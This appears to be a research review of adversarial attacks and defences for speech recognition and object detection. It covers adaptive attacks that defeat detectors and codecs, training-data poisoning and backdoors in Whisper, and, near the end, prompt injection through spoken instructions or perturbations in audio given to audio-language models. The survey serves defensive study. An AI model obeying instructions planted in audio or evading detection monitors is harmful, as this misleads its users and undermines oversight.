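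Object detectors have several losses, and a change to the image that raises one can lower another. If brightening a pixel raises the class loss by 2 and lowers the box loss by 2, an attack on the sum does not change that pixel, and the detector never learns to resist either change. Nguyen and colleagues describe one method that generates training attacks from several losses, and another that rebalances the loss so that no object class has too much influence.

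Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that adversarial training doesn't suit speech because it lowers accuracy on ordinary speech, which would annoy voice assistant users, and may not help against signal-processing attacks. Chen and colleagues raised much the same objections in 2021. The accuracy claim can be checked against results from Liao and colleagues in June 2026. They tested their attack, which changes speech features and resynthesises the recording, on four adversarially trained versions of Whisper small and on several defences that process the input. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech.

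| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training, four versions | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
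| Feature attack | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

Adversarial training added about one wrong word in every 100. That is a fifth more errors than before, but hardly a reason to rule the method out. In Mandarin, the adversarially trained models even made fewer errors on clean speech than the undefended one, probably because they had learned from more of the data.

Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model, so none of the attacks was adaptive. The low error rates in the table therefore show only that these perturbations don't carry over to the defended models. An attacker with the defended model's weights could run projected gradient descent on that model and would probably do better. The feature attack's success is stronger evidence, because the attack beat the defences without being designed to. Adversarial training seems to protect a recogniser mainly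 from the kind of change used in its training.

The objection about signal-processing attacks is convincing for commands that people hear as noise. These commands have nearly the same features as ordinary spoken ones, so a recogniser can't learn to reject one and accept the other. The objection is less convincing for Kenansville, which deletes faint parts of clear speech and so changes the features. Training on recordings altered this way might help, as training on noisy calls seems to have helped Google's telephone model.

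Chen and colleagues also note that nobody had tried two other defences from image research on speech, perhaps because of the training required. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the outputs of the first, and gradient masking makes the model's output less sensitive to small changes. This gap may not matter much, because *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already shown that attacks could defeat distillation on images, and hiding gradients often just makes an attack look weaker than it could be.

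### Changing the input before the model receives it

Compression, smoothing, down-sampling and denoising all rely on the perturbation being easier to destroy than the speech or picture. A company can put these defences in front of any model without retraining it.

Żelasko and colleagues tested two such defences in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). One adds random noise, and the other uses a vocoder to rebuild the waveform from its mel features, which removes any detail those features don't contain. They used 100 LibriSpeech recordings and the masked attack by Qin and colleagues, which tries to make the system transcribe a chosen sentence. One of the systems they tested, Espresso, is an encoder-decoder transformer.

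| System | Word error rate, no attack | Under attack, against the speaker's words | Under attack, against the attacker's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| With vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| With vocoder and noise in training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, but the attacker knows the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
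| With vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| With vocoder and noise in training | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

The adaptive attacker computed gradients through the vocoder and the recogniser together. The attack ruined the transcript but didn't produce the chosen sentence, and Żelasko and colleagues concluded that the vocoder is a useful countermeasure. However, their attack on Deep Speech 2 used at most 125 steps, while Carlini and Wagner used up to 5,000, so an attack with more steps might have succeeded.

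Compression is harder to attack because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) studies codecs that use neural networks to compress speech. Such a codec turns the sound into vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook. A second codebook approximates what is left over, and each later codebook does the same for the remaining error. Suppose a vector is just one number, the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The codec stores 0.83 as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If an attacker raises the number to 0.85, the result is still 0.8, so the codec has removed the perturbation.

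An attacker can get round this by pretending, during the gradient computation, that the codec returns its input unchanged. A better method replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries:

weight of entry e = exp(−(distance to e)² / τ), divided by the sum of this quantity over all entries

With τ = 0.1, the first codebook turns 0.83 into 0.844 and 0.85 into 0.865, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. The attacker lowers τ during the attack until the average approaches real rounding, then runs the final test with the real codec.

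The table gives word error rates for two limits on how much an attack can change any sample, each expressed as a fraction of the recording's peak amplitude. In the last column, the attacks on the codecs treat the codec as if it left the audio unchanged.

| Defence | Whisper base, limit 0.001, attacker ignores the codec | Wav2Vec 2.0, same attack | Whisper base, limit 0.005, attacker knows the codec |
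|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% |

MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made Wav2Vec 2.0 worse, because at the low bit rates used, the compression did more harm than the perturbation. The neural codecs' excellent results suggest a poor attack rather than a strong defence, because an attacker who knew about the codecs and could make changes five times as large caused fewer errors than one who ignored them.

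The weighted-average attack confirmed this by causing substantially more errors, especially when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had generally worked best against the attacker who ignored the codec, since using few codebooks damages the speech and using many preserves the perturbation. The weighted-average attack removed most of that advantage. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune the attack separately for each codec, so a stronger one may exist.

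In vision, defences that alter the input work worst against physical attacks such as patches, which matter most outside the laboratory. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that denoising and rescaling do little against patches, because a patch can change its pixels by any amount. Physical attackers also usually train their patches to survive blurring and changes of scale. Altering the input should also do little against speech attacks designed for playback in a room, since these already have to withstand noise and the loss of some frequencies.

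### Looking for inconsistencies

Detection methods check whether an input is adversarial without changing it. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the same part of the full transcript. Ordinary speech gives similar text either way, but a perturbation designed to produce a whole sentence often depends on the whole recording. Suppose the full transcript is "open the door and turn off the light", but the first half alone gives "often the dog in". Three of the four words differ, a word error rate of 75%, so the system flags the recording.

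An adaptive attacker adds the check to the loss:

loss(whole recording, target) + loss(first part, first part of the target)

If the defender cuts the audio at a random point, the attacker can average over many cuts, as in expectation over transformation. The check may also miss Kenansville, which Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested against it. That attack has no target sentence for the cut to disrupt, so the transcripts of the part and the whole may well contain similar mistakes.

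In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) describe a newer check that runs one recogniser at three numerical precisions, two of which round more coarsely than the usual 32 bits. The rounding rarely changes the transcript of ordinary speech but often disrupts a finely tuned perturbation. When they built attacks against Whisper at 32 bits and then ran it at one of the coarser precisions, 61% of the attacks no longer produced the attacker's exact sentence. Their detector averages the word error rates between the three transcripts and flags the audio if the average is unusually high.

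The usual score for detectors of this kind, AUROC, is the probability that a random attacked recording looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The precision check scored 0.91 to 0.98 on two types of recogniser but only 0.75 to 0.86 on Whisper and another transformer. The part-and-whole comparison scored 0.81 to 0.96, after the team left out recordings of one or two words, on which it failed completely. This is a serious gap for a voice assistant, because many commands are that short. DistriBlock scored 0.94 to 0.99 by measuring how uncertain the recogniser is about each token:

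entropy = −Σ p · ln p, summed over the possible tokens

Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.15, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03.

A detector with a high AUROC may raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary commands will raise about 500 false alarms for every real attack.

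Pizarro and colleagues then attacked the detectors adaptively on German speech. For the precision check, they minimised the average loss over all three precisions. Every attack produced its exact target. The table also includes two combinations of the precision check with DistriBlock.

| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
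| Precision check | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Both scores together | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy at all three precisions | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

At 0 dB, the perturbation is about as loud as the speech, so the combinations make the perturbation harder to hide. But these ratios come from an attack of 1,000 steps, and a better attacker might find a quieter perturbation. Loudness also wouldn't deter someone whose commands are meant to sound like noise.

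A system can also use several different recognisers to check one another, as in MVP-EARS, which *Safety in Embodied AI* lists. This defence works better for speech than for images, because audio that makes one recogniser output the attacker's chosen sentence rarely does the same to another. The defender should pick models that differ in design and pretraining, such as Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper. An adaptive attacker would optimise against both, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether their attack would then work on Whisper.

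Recognisers' ordinary mistakes limit this method. In the tests by Pizarro and colleagues, Whisper got about a quarter of clean LibriSpeech sentences at least slightly wrong. If two recognisers each had that error rate, and their errors were independent and never identical, they would disagree on about 44% of sentences (1 − 0.75²). The system therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to keep the differences small enough to go undetected.

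For object detectors, the nearest equivalent is the check for objects that don't fit the scene, which attackers can evade by choosing plausible false labels. The check also does little against attacks that hide a pedestrian, because a street with one person fewer still looks normal. Nguyen and colleagues report that some researchers instead train detectors to rely less on context, so that a misleading background has less influence.

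### A voice or a loudspeaker?

Liveness detection checks whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues consider it promising because every adversarial example that has worked over the air needed a loudspeaker, whatever network it attacked. They say images have no equivalent, since an adversarial picture doesn't show whether a person or a machine produced it.

Checking for a live source is useful only when the genuine signal has to come from a living body. That isn't the case for most objects that detectors look for. A genuine road sign is a printed surface, and a patterned shirt is a real shirt. It is the case for faces, and face recognition systems often check whether the camera sees a live person or a photograph.

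The main weakness of liveness detection is its limited range. One method in Abdullah and colleagues' survey works only within 6 centimetres, and others have no reported range. The best method works at 5 metres and withstands adaptive attackers, but the far corner of an average American room is about 6 metres away. Several methods use machine-learning models, which an attacker can fool, and some require extra sensors, which manufacturers with thin profit margins may not want to pay for.

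Liveness detection also can't help when the sound arrives as a file or over a telephone line. A caller who wants to keep her words out of a surveillance system is a living person, even if software alters her voice on the way. A laser attack uses no loudspeaker, so a method that relies on traces of one might miss it.

### Finding and removing patches

A patch covers only part of the picture, so a defence can try to find it and paint over it. This is less often possible with speech, because sounds mix and cutting out a perturbation usually cuts out the words it overlaps. The muting sound for Whisper is an exception, since it comes before the speech.

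Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They made 94 patches with full access to the detectors and pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. The table covers the nine defences without a formal guarantee and shows the average precision for detecting people when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average | Worst case | Time per image |
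|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | Generative model of ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Large segmentation model | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Network trained to detect patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Strong variation between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Network trained to detect patches | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
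| Jedi | Regions with high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity in the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

PAD, LGS, Jedi and DIFFender are too slow for a surveillance system that checks two frames a second, because it has only half a second for each frame.

NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so finding the patch accurately doesn't guarantee that the detection is restored. PAD often marks parts of the background as well as the patch. In a test with 30 printed patches and 540 photographs, it sometimes mistook the person for the patch. Painting over the person hides them from the detector, which is what the attacker wants, and PAD did worse than many other defences in that test. All the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on.

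Painting over adversarial patches helped detectors least when the patches looked like natural pictures. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is because the defences' training data contained too few patches of this kind. They found little difference in fine, high-contrast detail between natural-looking patches and others, which counts against the earlier explanation that natural-looking patches lack such detail. The training-data explanation is plausible, but these patches were also weak attacks. Without any defence, the detectors still reached 71% to 73% under them, compared with 34% to 44% under the other patches in that comparison, so the defences had much less to restore.

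Retraining three of the defences on the new images raised average precision by 15 percentage points. Much of the gain came from one case, in which SAC rose from 4% to 71% on a patch that the new training images didn't include. Adyolo rose only from 18% to 22% on the same patch.

Adaptive attacks defeated SAC easily and got past LGS by making the patch smoother, which attackers who print their patches tend to do anyway. PAD resisted them well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and they attribute DIFFender's relative robustness to its randomness. Neither reason is very reassuring after what happened to the neural codecs, since someone may find a usable approximation for PAD, and an attacker can average over DIFFender's random choices. Zmask and Jedi performed poorly to begin with, but they have a better kind of robustness,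 because a patch that avoids strong activity or high entropy also fools the detector less.

### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within certain limits can change the output, whatever the attacker knows. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

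σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

For speech, the guarantee is tiny. Żelasko and colleagues used noise with a σ of 0.01. If 99% of the noisy copies gave the same sentence, the limit would be 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.023. Spread evenly over the 80,000 samples of a five-second command, that allows a change of only 0.00008 per sample, which is less than the 0.0001 of the weakest attack in their tests. More noise would extend the guarantee, but at a σ of 0.1 both recognisers got at least 70% of words wrong. Even at 0.01, Espresso's word error rate rose from 4.4% to 11.9%, or to 5.6% if it had trained with noise. A majority for one exact sentence is also hard to get, because transcripts that differ by a single word count as votes for different sentences. Żelasko and colleagues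 used the noise only as a practical defence and reported error rates, not guarantees.

Taking a majority vote makes little sense for a detector, because it returns coordinates. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that takes the median instead. If five noisy copies put the left edge of a box at 298, 299, 300, 302 and 640, the median is 300, while the mean is about 368. A perturbation half as long as σ, the standard deviation of the noise, can move the median only within the 31st to 69th percentiles of the values from noisy copies of the clean picture. The method also has to match boxes that belong to the same object across the copies.

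Such limits on length are useless against patches. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each of its 7,500 colour values by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes a change of length about 35. Noise strong enough to cover a change that large would make the picture unrecognisable. Certified patch defences therefore give guarantees for patches up to a certain size and number. ObjectSeeker, for example, cuts the picture along many lines and runs the detector on the pieces, some of which contain no patch.

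With one patch and YOLOv3, the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard both reached an average precision of 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet and 32% without a defence. The attack was not designed to get around the defences, but certified guarantees are meant to cover attacks that are, so these scores don't show that NutNet is safer. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker uses a larger patch or more patches than the defender assumed, and ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

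### Which attacks to defend against first

Abdullah and colleagues urged researchers to start with signal-processing attacks. They reasoned that attackers rarely have a commercial recogniser's weights and that gradient attacks hardly ever transfer, so the real threat was attacks that had worked without the weights.

The principle is sensible, but the list of such attacks has grown. Products built on Whisper use weights that attackers can download. Liao and colleagues computed their feature attack on Whisper small, and it also caused word error rates of 53% on Whisper large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0. Gradient attacks that only need to cause errors now belong near the top of the list too. The original argument holds better for attacks that must make an unknown recogniser output a chosen sentence.

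Signal-processing attacks also remain hard to stop. Abdullah and colleagues suggest redesigning feature extraction, but engineers took decades to develop the current methods, and a replacement might make recognisers less accurate without making them safer. In 2020 they knew of no defence against attacks over the telephone, and they wanted research to focus on these attacks because they work most reliably on real surveillance systems. The defender in that case is whoever records the calls, and a successful defence would let them transcribe the caller's words correctly.

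## What the surveys list as unresolved

Abdullah et al., Chen et al., Nguyen et al. and Serban et al. all list questions for later research. The table merges overlapping questions. "Advanced" means later work has produced evidence but no general answer. "Open" means the question still has no accepted answer, although people may have worked on it.

| Question | Named by | Field | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
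| When attacks transfer between models | Abdullah and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
| How the timing of words affects transfer | Chen and colleagues | Speech | Open |
| Training a surrogate with few queries | Chen and colleagues | Both | Open |
| Using several surrogate recognisers at once | Chen and colleagues | Both | Settled: it can work |
| Query attacks on whole sentences | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Advanced |
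| Attacks that work on any recogniser design | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Advanced |
| Chosen commands in clean audio, by air or telephone | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Advanced |
| The same using only signal processing | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Open |
| Defences against attackers without the weights | Abdullah and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
| Weaknesses and defences at each stage of a recogniser | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Advanced |
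| Safer feature extraction | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Open |
| Poisoning and privacy attacks on speech | Abdullah and colleagues | Both | Settled: they are possible |
| Detecting attacks over telephone lines | Abdullah and colleagues | Speech | Open |
| Measures of what people notice | Abdullah and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Serban and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
| Errors that loudspeakers add | Chen and colleagues | Speech | Open |
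| Speech attacks in cars and streets | Chen and colleagues | Speech | Open |
| How well simulated conditions match real ones | Chen and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
| Attacks on audio down-sampling | Chen and colleagues | Speech | Open |
| Altering only part of a recording | Chen and colleagues | Speech | Advanced |
| The best loss for an attack | Chen and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
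| Distillation and gradient masking for speech | Chen and colleagues | Speech | Open, but unpromising |
| What makes newer detectors robust | Nguyen and colleagues | Vision | Advanced |
| Defences for small objects | Nguyen and colleagues | Vision | Open |
| Attacks by rendering | Nguyen and colleagues | Vision | Open |
| Cameras combined with LiDAR, and video | Nguyen and colleagues | Vision | Advanced for video |
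| Physical benchmarks and shared test protocols | Nguyen and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
| Why adversarial examples exist | Serban and colleagues | Both | Open |
| Their real effect on security and safety | Serban and colleagues | Both | Open |
| Certified defences for large models | Serban and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
| Cheaper robust training | Serban and colleagues | Both | Open |
| Which defences are worth their cost | Serban and colleagues | Both | Advanced |
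| Models that learn more abstract concepts | Serban and colleagues | Both | Open |

### Poisoning a speech recogniser

A poisoning attack alters some of a model's training data, whereas an adversarial example alters the input to a finished model. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues knew of no poisoning attacks on speech systems.

G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, describe their work as the first to discuss how poisoning can degrade speech recognisers. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they add one-step gradient perturbations to LibriSpeech test recordings and report the resulting error rates, but describe no training on the altered recordings. For DeepSpeech, the error rates in the "poisoning" experiment are identical to those in their ordinary attack at all three perturbation sizes that the experiments share (10.84%, 18.41% and 51.35%). The results reported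 as poisoning are therefore probably results for adversarial examples.

The paper's ordinary attack takes under ten seconds per recording but is weaker than the abstract suggests. At the signal-to-noise ratio mentioned in the abstract, 35 dB, the attack raised the word error rate of Whisper tiny only from 5.60% to 5.66%.

A real poisoning attack had appeared five years earlier. *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) poisoned the training data so that the finished recogniser would transcribe one chosen recording wrongly, for example as "three nine two" when the speaker said "three eight two". The recogniser was a hybrid that, like Kaldi, builds words from states.

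VenoMave first picks a sequence of states that commonly makes up "nine". For each frame of the spoken "eight", it then takes training frames that already belong to the desired "nine" state and alters them until they surround the target frame in the network's feature space:

minimise over the poison frames: average over surrogates of ‖Φ(target) − average of Φ(poison frames)‖² / ‖Φ(target)‖²

Here Φ is the output of every layer except the last. Suppose it has only two values, and three poison frames lie at (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 3). The target frame lies at their average, (2, 1). Because the last layer is linear, its score for the average of several points is the average of their scores. If training makes it score "nine" higher than "eight" by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 on the poison frames, it will score "nine" higher by 0.5 on the target.

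The attacker doesn't know the final network, so VenoMave trains new surrogates from scratch at each step. The poisoned recordings keep their correct transcripts, and listeners transcribed more than 85% of them as the original words, so someone checking the data by ear would find little wrong.

On a collection of spoken digits, the attack poisoned 25 seconds of audio on average, or 0.17% of the training set, and succeeded 86.67% of the time. The success rate was at most 73.33% when the target recording passed through a simulated room. On Speech Commands, which has a larger vocabulary, about two minutes of poisoned audio gave a success rate of 80%. These attacks changed a single word in one recording, so they are weak evidence about attacks on whole sentences. The amount of poisoned audio might also have to grow with the training set. For LibriSpeech's 960 hours, 0.17% would be about 1.6 hours.

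### Backdoors

A backdoor attack works on any recording that contains a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some training recordings and pairs them with the desired output. If 50 of 10,000 training recordings contain it, the poisoning rate is 0.5%. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes crowdsourced datasets as vulnerable, because anyone who contributes recordings can contribute poisoned ones.

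In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) planted backdoors in Whisper during fine-tuning, using environmental sounds as triggers for phrases of different lengths, and found Whisper highly vulnerable. Other triggers are harder to notice. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* describes one attack that uses background noise and another that changes the pitch or timbre of the voice, and *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes one that uses an ultrasonic pulse.

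An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal a backdoor if the model behaves normally without the trigger, so researchers report both accuracy on clean recordings and success on recordings with the trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, "speech recognition" means choosing one label from a fixed list, so success there is weak evidence that the attack would work on sentence transcription. Bartolini and colleagues attack Whisper, which is closer to the systems people use for transcription.

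Bartolini and colleagues tried to defend Whisper with a voice activity detector, which removes stretches without speech. Its success varied with the trigger and the test conditions. This is plausible, since such a filter can remove a sound between words but not one that overlaps them. *SpeechGuard* (July 2026) still describes a lack of backdoor defences designed for speech recognition.

Poisoning can also protect speakers. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that alters people's recordings to change the mel-based features as much as possible while changing the sound little. A model trained on these recordings without permission is likely to be unreliable.

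### Finding out what a model learned from

Membership inference, the privacy attack that researchers have studied most directly, is an attempt to determine whether a recording was in the training data. A model usually has a lower loss on recordings it was trained on. Suppose the losses are 0.2 and 0.5 on two training recordings and 0.4 and 0.9 on two others. The training recording has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so an attack that uses the loss to infer membership has an AUROC of 0.75.

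*Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection* (2024) reports that speech recognisers are vulnerable to membership inference attacks, but that these attacks typically require expensive shadow models, which the attacker trains to learn how a model treats recordings it was and wasn't trained on. The attacker also has to submit the person's real voice to the target model, which may leak it again.

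*AudioTrace* (November 2026) applies membership inference to audio-language models. Its attacker has the audio file but doesn't know which questions or tasks accompanied it in training. On versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN-2, the attack's AUROC rose with the number of passes through the training data, while a competing method stayed close to chance. The attack also worked better when training had included questions and answers as well as captions and transcripts.

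The rise with repeated training is useful evidence that the score depends on the model, because a program that used only the files would get the same score however long the model had trained. Such a program can tell the training recordings from the others if they are older or noisier. This is a common flaw in membership tests, and *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) cites a paper on it, "Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models".

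### Detecting attacks over the telephone

Abdullah and colleagues compared five defences, four for sound played through the air and one for audio files. None was for telephone calls, and checking for a live speaker does not help against a real caller.

The operator of a surveillance system could still examine the recogniser's output, for instance by comparing two recognisers or measuring how uncertain one is. But dropped packets and poor microphones also cause uncertain transcripts. The Kenansville attack is especially hard to distinguish from normal telephone audio because many codecs also remove faint parts of the sound.

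G and colleagues trained a classifier to detect perturbed speech and report precision and recall of 98% to 100%. The classifier also correctly accepted recordings with added white noise. These results come from tests on audio files, using the same kind of one-step perturbation it was trained to detect and no adaptive attacker, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on calls.

A traditional telephone line might stop some attacks because it acts as a low-pass filter, which Wong and Shen found could be an effective defence against sounds that mute Whisper. The caller could respond by computing a muting sound from frequencies the line carries.

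Detection might be enough to defeat her even if the system can't recover her words. Her speech has to remain clear to her friend, so an employee who listens to a flagged call will understand it too.

### Altering part of a recording

Some attacks on image classifiers change only a few pixels, or even one. In 2021 Chen and colleagues knew of no research on whether attacks on speech recognition could change a similarly small part of the audio, and they were concerned about how much computation this would take. The image method they considered computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input. This takes 784 × 10 = 7,840 derivatives for an image of a handwritten digit, but 69 million for one second of speech with Kaldi's 8,629 outputs.

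An attacker can avoid most of this work by computing the derivatives of a single loss and changing only the parts of the input where those derivatives are largest.

Kenansville had also caused errors by altering a single speech sound, earlier evidence that partial changes can work. The muting sound for Whisper doesn't alter the speech. It lasts 0.64 seconds, which is 11% of the audio when it is played before a five-second command. Raina and colleagues argue that playing a sound before the speech is more practical than adding one on top of it.

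These attacks cause errors or silence. An attacker should find it harder to produce a chosen sentence by altering a small part of a long recording, because the recogniser can still transcribe the rest. An encoder-decoder might be easier to steer than a CTC model, since each token it outputs influences the next.

Altering fewer audio samples doesn't necessarily make an attack less noticeable. If the attacker concentrates the same energy into an eighth of the time, the perturbation's amplitude rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A short burst may be more obvious than a faint hiss unless a loud sound masks it.

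### Small objects

Nguyen and colleagues knew of no attacks or defences designed specifically for small objects, although their transfer tests suggest that these are needed. When attacked with perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, for example, the largest version of RTMDet lost 18.9% of its average precision on small objects and 5.6% on large ones.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which averages the results for each object size over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. If an attack moves a 100-by-100-pixel box sideways by four pixels, the box still has an overlap of 0.92 with the object and passes nine thresholds. A 20-by-20 box moved the same distance has an overlap of 0.67 and passes four. Researchers would need to separate missed objects from slightly misplaced boxes before choosing a defence, because the two problems need different remedies.

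Existing defences also have fewer pixels to work with when objects are small. If a 10-by-10-pixel patch covers part of a 20-by-20-pixel object, painting over the patch removes a quarter of the object's pixels. Enlarging the image adds no information and enlarges the perturbation too. A longer lens captures more detail of the object, but also of any printed pattern.

### Attacks by rendering

A rendering attack rotates, shifts, relights or recolours the whole image instead of choosing a change for each pixel:

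maximise over θ: loss( f( r(x, θ) ), y(θ) )

Here r is the rendering function, θ is its settings, and y(θ) is the correct answer after the change. There are few settings, so an attacker may not need gradients. Rotating an image by up to 30 degrees either way in one-degree steps, and shifting it by up to 10 pixels in each direction in one-pixel steps, gives 61 × 21 × 21 = 26,901 images. A detector that processes 45 images a second can check them all in ten minutes.

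Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have studied such attacks much less for detectors than for image classifiers. Testing detectors is complicated because rotating an image moves the correct boxes, whereas a classifier's correct label stays the same. Suppose an oval object fills a box 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and a tester rotates the picture by 10 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated object is 111 by 296 pixels. If the tester instead rotates the corners of the old box and draws an upright box around them, that box is 151 by 313 pixels. If the tester treats this larger box as correct, a perfect detection would overlap it by only 0.70 and fail at the stricter thresholds, so the detector would seem vulnerable even though it made no mistake.

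A simulator avoids this problem because it can compute the true box in every view. The simulator that Liu and colleagues used to design their car pattern could also search for views in which a detector misses an ordinary car. Such failures matter for safety even without an attacker, because a low sun or an unusual camera angle can occur by chance.

Defences against one kind of image transformation may not work against another. Serban and colleagues describe networks designed to handle rotation that resisted small shifts and rotations much better than ordinary networks did, but local distortions only slightly better.

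### LiDAR and video

Nguyen and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate LiDAR distance measurements while the camera image looks normal. LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from about 30 metres away, because the light travels there and back.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an attacker can hide an object from the camera 60% of the time and from the LiDAR 30% of the time, independently. If the car reacts when either sensor detects something, the attack succeeds 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). If the car reacts only when both do, the attack succeeds 72% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). But a car that reacts to either sensor is easier to stop with a fake object, because the attacker has to fool only one. Serban and colleagues suggest a similar cross-check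 for road signs, using maps.

Video had received more attention than the survey's list of open areas implies. The survey's table includes UEA, an attack from a paper on detection in both images and video. The later attack TrackFlood also targets video.

An attacker could also exploit the rules that link frames. If a tracker confirms a pedestrian only after three detections in a row, hiding him in every third frame prevents confirmation, even though the detector finds him in two-thirds of the frames. A less strict rule would prevent this but let through more false detections.

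### What the lists missed: models that take instructions

The speech surveys of 2020 and 2021 assume that a recogniser outputs text. In an audio-language model, an encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a language model uses these together with a written or spoken request to compose an answer. An attacker can choose the answer directly:

minimise over δ: −Σ ln p( next token of the chosen answer | x + δ, request, earlier tokens )

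This loss is almost the same as in a targeted attack on Whisper, but the attack can succeed even when the transcript is correct. For example, if someone asks an assistant to summarise a voicemail, the perturbation could make it answer "The meeting is cancelled" even if it would still transcribe every word correctly when asked to. A defence that compares transcripts from two recognisers would not detect this attack.

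The attacker often doesn't know the user's request. One solution is to average the loss over many likely requests, as expectation over transformation averages it over camera angles. The attacker may not need a perturbation at all, because a recording can contain an ordinary spoken instruction that the model treats as coming from its user. A more robust encoder would not stop this attack, since the encoder has processed the words correctly.

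Detectors such as Grounding DINO and GLIP accept text as well as images. A user types "person" or "red suitcase", and the detector looks for image regions whose features match those of the words. Nguyen and colleagues attacked these detectors only through the image.

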